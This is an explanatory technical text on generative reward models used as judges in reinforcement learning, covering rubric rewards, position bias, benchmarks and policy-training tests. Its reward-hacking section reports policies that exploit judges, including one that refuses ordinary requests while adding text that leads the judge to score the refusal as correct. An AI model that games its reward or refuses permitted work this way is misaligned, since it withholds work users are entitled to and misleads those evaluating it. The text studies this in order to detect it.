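In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model at Huawei with a judge that fills in rubrics. Stronger models write each question's rubric in advance, with an average of about three criteria. If a program can check a criterion, the judge copies the relevant value from the response and the program compares it with the correct one. The judge scores the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. It covers all the criteria in one structured output, so judging eight responses takes eight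 calls.

The reward is a weighted sum of the criterion scores, but it drops to zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two essential criteria. Before summing, the method stretches the scores within each group, so that text-recognition scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91 might become 1, 0.75 and 0.5. This makes good responses easier to distinguish in GRPO. Taken literally, though, these rules can give zero reward to a response that comes a close second on two essential criteria scored this way. Only the best score in the group becomes 1, so the response counts as only partly satisfying both criteria.

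The judge matched the combined labels of several stronger models on 95.0% of criteria, up from 71.7% before training. Yu and colleagues also wrote adversarial responses designed to earn undeserved credit, which succeeded on 18.0% of criteria. When the judge was given the correct values, that rate rose to 22.4%, while accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed, at 94.6%. Hiding the correct values therefore protects against a weakness that average accuracy doesn't reveal and that training a policy will tend to exploit.

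For its open-weight model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason about two responses, score each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and rate the comparison from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). At each training step, the policy generated 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. Judging every pair of responses to the same prompt would have taken 15,360 calls to the reward model. NVIDIA instead arranged each group of 16 in a ring and compared each response only with its two neighbours, which took 2,048 calls. Each response appeared first in one comparison and second in the other, and its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

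When two scores are equal, the comparison rating $s_r$ breaks the tie by adding $3.5-s_r$ to the first score and subtracting it from the second. If both responses score 4 and the rating is 2, the adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5. That gap of 3 is larger than the gap of 2 between responses the judge scored 5 and 3, so the tie-breaker can exaggerate differences.

Training with this reward made the policy's own reasoning much longer, even though the judge saw only the final answers. The team then added a length term that sums to zero within each group. If three responses contain 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens of reasoning, their rewards change by +0.25, 0 and −0.25. A similar term applies to the length of the answer, and the shortest response gets a bonus if its quality score is in the group's top fifth. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

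*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a similar judge and the same length adjustments but went back to comparing all pairs to improve the quality of the signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the most recent report, published in October, dropped comparisons within the group. Its judge compares every response with one fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B-it, a strong open model from Google, and the reward is the mean of its scores on separate criteria instead of one overall score. The team also penalised long reasoning when training the judge. This penalty and a faster way of generating tokens together made policy training substantially faster. A strong reference delays the point at which every response beats it, and averaging over criteria leaves fewer ties than a single score.

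## Testing the reward model on fixed data and in policy training

Developers first test a reward model on fixed comparisons, because these tests take little compute and expose obvious faults. But a policy produces new kinds of responses as it trains, so a reward model can pass every fixed test and still lead to a poor policy. Developers therefore run later tests on the policy's own outputs, and in the last test they train a policy with the reward model.

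### Both orders, and verdicts that no program can read

Showing each pair in both orders sorts a judge's results into four groups. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on pairs of formal mathematical proofs, gives enough figures to work out all four:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right only when the correct proof is first | Right only when it is second | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
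| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% | 25.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 9.4% | 85.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The DeepSeek model nearly always picks the first proof, so its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 52%, close to chance. It is right in both orders less often than the 25% expected from random guessing.

Consistency alone isn't enough either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same answer in both orders on 98.4% of pairs, but there was no pair where it was right in both. The paper concludes that this model consistently selects the wrong proof. That would require the model to tell the proofs apart, so a more likely explanation may be that its verdicts were unreadable and were counted as wrong.

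A judge that chooses the first and second responses equally often on average can also still favor one position within individual batches. The judge in *Writing-Zero* (2025) initially preferred the second response. Reinforcement learning brought the average share of second choices close to 50%, but the share still swung from batch to batch until the team added a correction for position bias. A policy learns from one batch at a time, so developers should plot the share for each batch as well as the average.

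Evaluations should report the share of a judge's verdicts that are unreadable and its accuracy on the rest separately, to show whether training improved the judgments or only their format. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a stronger model's traces and found that 5–10% of their outputs were malformed. Reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%, and most of the improvement from that stage came from better formatting. If 8% of a judge's verdicts are unreadable and 85% of the rest are right, its overall accuracy is $0.92\times0.85=78.2\%$, and fixing the format alone would raise it to 85%.

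During policy training, unreadable verdicts can undo the protection of judging each pair in both orders. Raychev and colleagues' code adds the verdicts from the two orders and counts an unreadable one as zero, so the readable verdict alone decides the pair. If 8% of verdicts are unreadable, independently of each other, a single order decides $2\times0.08\times0.92=14.7\%$ of pairs.

### Style, unfamiliar prompts and the policy's own outputs

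The hard pairs in RM-Bench test whether style misleads a reward model, and pairs unlike its training data test whether its accuracy generalizes. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that reward models can lose accuracy when the subject, question difficulty or reasoning format changes. Varying one of these at a time makes the cause of a drop easier to find.

Public benchmarks become less useful as developers tune their models to them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built mostly from unreleased prompts that people had written to chatbots. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, because the model now has to pick one right answer out of four. A model that prefers the right answer to a single wrong one 90% of the time would prefer it to all three wrong ones only $0.9^3 \approx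 73\%$ of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less for existing public models than for models the team had trained itself, which suggests that some developers had tuned to the older test.

RewardBench 2 also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. Training a policy with a judge that scored "red" well above "green" would lead the policy to answer "red" every time.

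These pairs may not resemble the ones the judge will compare in use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during policy training a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs on the training prompts, so accuracy on other pairs may be misleading. Two samples from one policy also tend to be closer in quality than a benchmark pair, and Pan and colleagues report that position bias is strongest when the gap in quality is small. The remedy is to sample pairs from the policy at intervals, have people or a trusted evaluator label them, and repeat the earlier tests. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so this test can detect large declines but not small ones.

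Monitoring is easier in mathematics because an answer key can supply the labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy with a judge that reads a solution and returns a probability of correctness without writing a trace. They checked every sample against the answer key but did not use the results in the reward. Over 25,600 samples, the judge's probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for token probabilities from the same base model. On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, however, the judge was overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. The judge is a product of Agnihotri and Kapoor's own company, and the result needs confirmation elsewhere.

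If accuracy on the policy's outputs falls, developers can retrain the judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels. Its method gives more weight to old training responses that the current policy is likely to write. Retraining after every few policy updates clearly improved results on summarization and chat. The method requires the probability that the original policy would write each response, and reweighting can't help with kinds of responses that the old data lacks.

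### A short training run

The most direct test is to train a policy with the judge for a while, then compare it with the starting policy using an evaluator that plays no part in the reward. The evaluator should preferably come from a different model family and have supplied none of the judge's training labels, because it would miss any weaknesses it shared with the judge.

A training run with random rewards shows how much the policy changes without an informative reward. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 4.65 points with rewards from their judge, by about the same amount with rewards from the answer key, and by 0.65 points with random rewards. They also evaluated one checkpoint twice and got 74.85% and 73.90%, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence of a real change.

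Policy training has to run long enough for problems to appear. Under one of Raychev and colleagues' trace-writing judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one around step 130, and both then declined. Lee and colleagues compared policies trained with LatentRM and with competing methods over 100-step runs, which would have been too short to show either decline.

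### When the more accurate judge trained the weaker policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev and colleagues, contains the fullest comparison of the two kinds of generative judge. They tested the judges on creative writing, using pairs of Reddit stories and treating the higher-voted story in each pair as the preferred one. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs as the reference evaluator, which they call Gold. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

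Gold then relabeled about 21,800 pairs, and the team trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its labels. The team used supervised fine-tuning for the answer-only judges and GRPO with an outcome reward for the trace-writing judges. It then used each judge to train a policy by online DPO. Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, the team saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. Gold compared the saved stories, and the team fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results to get Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

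The trace-writing judges agreed with Gold more often than the answer-only judges on fixed pairs at every size, but the answer-only judges did better in policy training in seven of eight matched settings. The table compares the policies at their highest ratings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy, in Elo points (95% interval) | Win rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
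| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

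The lead averages 126 points, and five of the eight intervals exclude zero. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives the same seven settings and a mean lead of 107. Policies trained with trace-writing judges also lost more between their peak and the end of the run, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy, even when the judges compared were checkpoints from the same training run. The team saved a 4-billion-parameter judge that writes reasoning traces every 50 training steps and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 version trained a better policy than the step-300 version.

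Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. But among trace-writing judges, the 8-billion-parameter model slightly beat the 14-billion-parameter one, 1507 to 1451.

Part of the explanation may be that accuracy counts errors without asking where they fall. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be how much more the policy favours the better response over the worse one than the reference policy does, in log-probability. If $\ell_+$ is the DPO loss with the right label and $\ell_-$ the loss with the wrong one, then

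$$\nabla_\theta\ell_- -\nabla_\theta\ell_+=\beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta$$

The damage from a wrong label therefore depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they mislabel different pairs. The judges also differ in which pairs they discard because the two orders cancel out. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they can't test it with their data.

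### What else could explain the reversal

The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in format, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of writing a trace. In the GRPO training, the team tried to reward consistency by doubling the reward for correct verdicts when the majority was right in both orders. But this doubles every nonzero reward in the group, and GRPO cancels the doubling when it divides by the standard deviation. The trace-writing judges therefore got no separate training signal for consistency.

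Gold may also have been biased towards models like itself. It was an answer-only Qwen3 model, and the judges and policies came from the same family. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges might revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar text. If so, Gold and the answer-only judges could share preferences that have little to do with good writing. Comparing Gold with the model it was fine-tuned from on early and late policy outputs would test this, but the team hasn't done so.

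The stories give another reason for doubt. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. Few readers would consider such repetition good creative writing, but Gold rated this policy above its trace-trained counterpart.

A different judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared the two kinds of policy on 80 story pairs and preferred the answer-only one in 42 (95% interval 42% to 63%). The count was 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter ones. This doesn't settle which policy is better, but the preference was clearly weaker than Gold's, whose Elo leads in those two settings imply about 27 and 33 wins, or 60 in total. The second judge saw each pair in only one order, with different instructions, and it too was an answer-only Qwen3 model.

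Each setting also had only one policy run, so the intervals in the table cover the sampling of Gold's comparisons but not variation between training runs. The evidence that choosing a judge by static accuracy can lead to the wrong choice is stronger than the evidence that answer-only judges generally provide better rewards.

### How well benchmark scores predict policies

Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predict reward model performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, where the reward model picks one of 16 responses from a fixed policy. The policy isn't trained on the reward model's scores in this setting, so the distribution of its responses doesn't change.

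They then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, close to that of a policy trained by DPO on similar data. Policy quality fell sharply when the reward model started from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. They advise developers to copy a top model's recipe instead of downloading the model.

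Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's true improvement. They trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and used another reward model as the reference. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Their theory explains why some errors do little harm. In a simplified model, the push on a response is its probability multiplied by its advantage, $\pi(y)A(y)$. An error about a response the policy almost never writes therefore has little effect. An error that leaves a response below the policy's average reward usually has little effect too, since training discourages that response anyway. Some errors help. If a mediocre response has probability 0.3 and advantage 0.5, its push is 0.15, while an excellent one with probability 0.01 and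 advantage 1 gets only 0.01. The policy quickly shifts towards the mediocre response and can keep producing it for a long time. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this.

Shang and colleagues therefore tried a measure that does not penalize a wrong ranking when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that quality also stayed below 0.4. One likely weakness is that it does not penalize a judge for scoring an excellent response below average, and the policy then never learns to write such a response.

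The theory is also relevant to rubrics that give partial credit. When prompts contained two instructions and one was much easier, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only full compliance sometimes taught the policy to follow both, but partial credit worked better in other cases.

Generative judges with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ just as much in policy training. RRM-32B, whose arguments were poor, was within 0.6 points of Qwen3-14B's accuracy on three benchmarks. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the same starting policy improved with Qwen3-14B. The reward rose steadily in both runs.

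Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict the scaling-laws study. Their reference was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it judges, and the judges used in training were Qwen3 models that scored each response from 0 to 9. The reference gave policies trained with answer-only judges lower and lower scores while their rewards rose to the maximum. Larger judges delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Policies trained with trace-writing judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept scoring higher under the reference.

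These trace-writing judges had learned from the reference's own traces before reinforcement learning. When the team skipped that stage, agreement with the reference at 4 billion parameters fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policies trained with these judges declined just like those trained with answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues' trace-writing judges also had no such stage, so the two studies agree on this point. Giving an answer-only judge criteria written by the reference raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7 but didn't stop the policy from declining either.

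In both studies, the highest-rated policies were trained with judges that worked the same way as the reference. In one study, the reference and these judges gave only answers. In the other, the reference also gave reasoning, and these judges had copied that reasoning. Rating each study's policies with the other study's reference would show how much of each result is due to this match.

### Reward hacking of generative judges

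Liu, Yu and colleagues then read outputs from their best-rated policies. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. All 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. The reference judge gave such answers high scores even after the team rewrote its instructions to warn against them. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, scoring 89.6% on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by that model, just behind OpenAI's o3.

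This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Scalar models are also vulnerable, but a generative judge reads the response as text in the same input as its instructions, so the response can influence the judgment directly. This can happen without anyone designing an attack, because the policy samples many responses and training makes the few that the judge happens to overrate more common. In the Llama run, the reference's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which suggests that the policy had found a trick that worked.

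*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes two conditions that make this worse in image generators, and both also apply to text. The policy keeps changing while the judge stays fixed, so over time the policy can learn to exploit the judge's weak points. GRPO can magnify trivial score differences. In a group of two responses that score 7.00 and 7.01, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 2 and 9.

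The classic sign is a reward that rises while the reference score falls. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter trace-writing judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the Gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By then, a policy trained with the untrained version of the same judge had a higher Gold rating, 542.

That sign is absent when the policy also exploits the reference, as in the Llama run, so developers have to look at the outputs. They can detect converging templates by counting repeated lines or measuring the share of responses with the same opening line. Sudden changes in length or refusal rate are also worth checking. Lambert adds that heavy optimisation can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even when no measured score falls. A second evaluator from another family helps, but GPT-4.1's failure shows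 that one trick can work on several judges, so people should read a sample of outputs before a policy goes into use.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Suppose a team has an answer-only judge and a trace-writing judge saved at steps 250 and 300 of its training. The team tests each on 1,000 fixed pairs and on 400 human-labeled pairs from the current policy. It then trains a policy with each judge for 400 steps. An evaluator from another model family compares each trained policy with the starting policy on 500 prompts. All the figures are invented.

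| | Trace-writing, step 250 | Trace-writing, step 300 | Answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fixed pairs, averaged over orders | 79% | 82% | 77% |
| Right in both orders | 70% | 71% | 68% |
| Unreadable verdicts | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Accuracy on pairs where style misleads | 74% | 71% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the policy's own pairs | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Policy's win rate at step 200 | 61% | 60% | 64% |
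| Policy's win rate at step 400 | 60% | 52% | 63% |
| Outputs with the same opening line at step 400 | 6% | 31% | 88% |

The step-300 judge is more accurate on the fixed data but less accurate on the policy's own pairs. The latter gap is four points, and each figure has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so that result is inconclusive. The team rules out the step-300 judge because of the training run, in which its policy fell from 60% to 52% while the reward from the judge kept rising. A drop of eight points is unlikely to be chance with 500 prompts.

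The answer-only judge's policy has the highest win rate, but its three-point lead is within the error, and 88% of its outputs begin the same way. The team therefore asks people to compare this policy blind with the step-250 judge's policy on 200 prompts not used in the earlier choices. People prefer the step-250 policy on 118 prompts, or 59%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The team deploys the step-250 judge, although it ranked second in accuracy on the fixed data. Because the full training run will last longer than 400 steps, the team repeats the tests on the policy's own pairs every 200 steps and keeps earlier policy checkpoints to return to. If people had split evenly, the answer-only judge's lower cost would have been a good reason to choose it, once the team had fixed the repeated openings.
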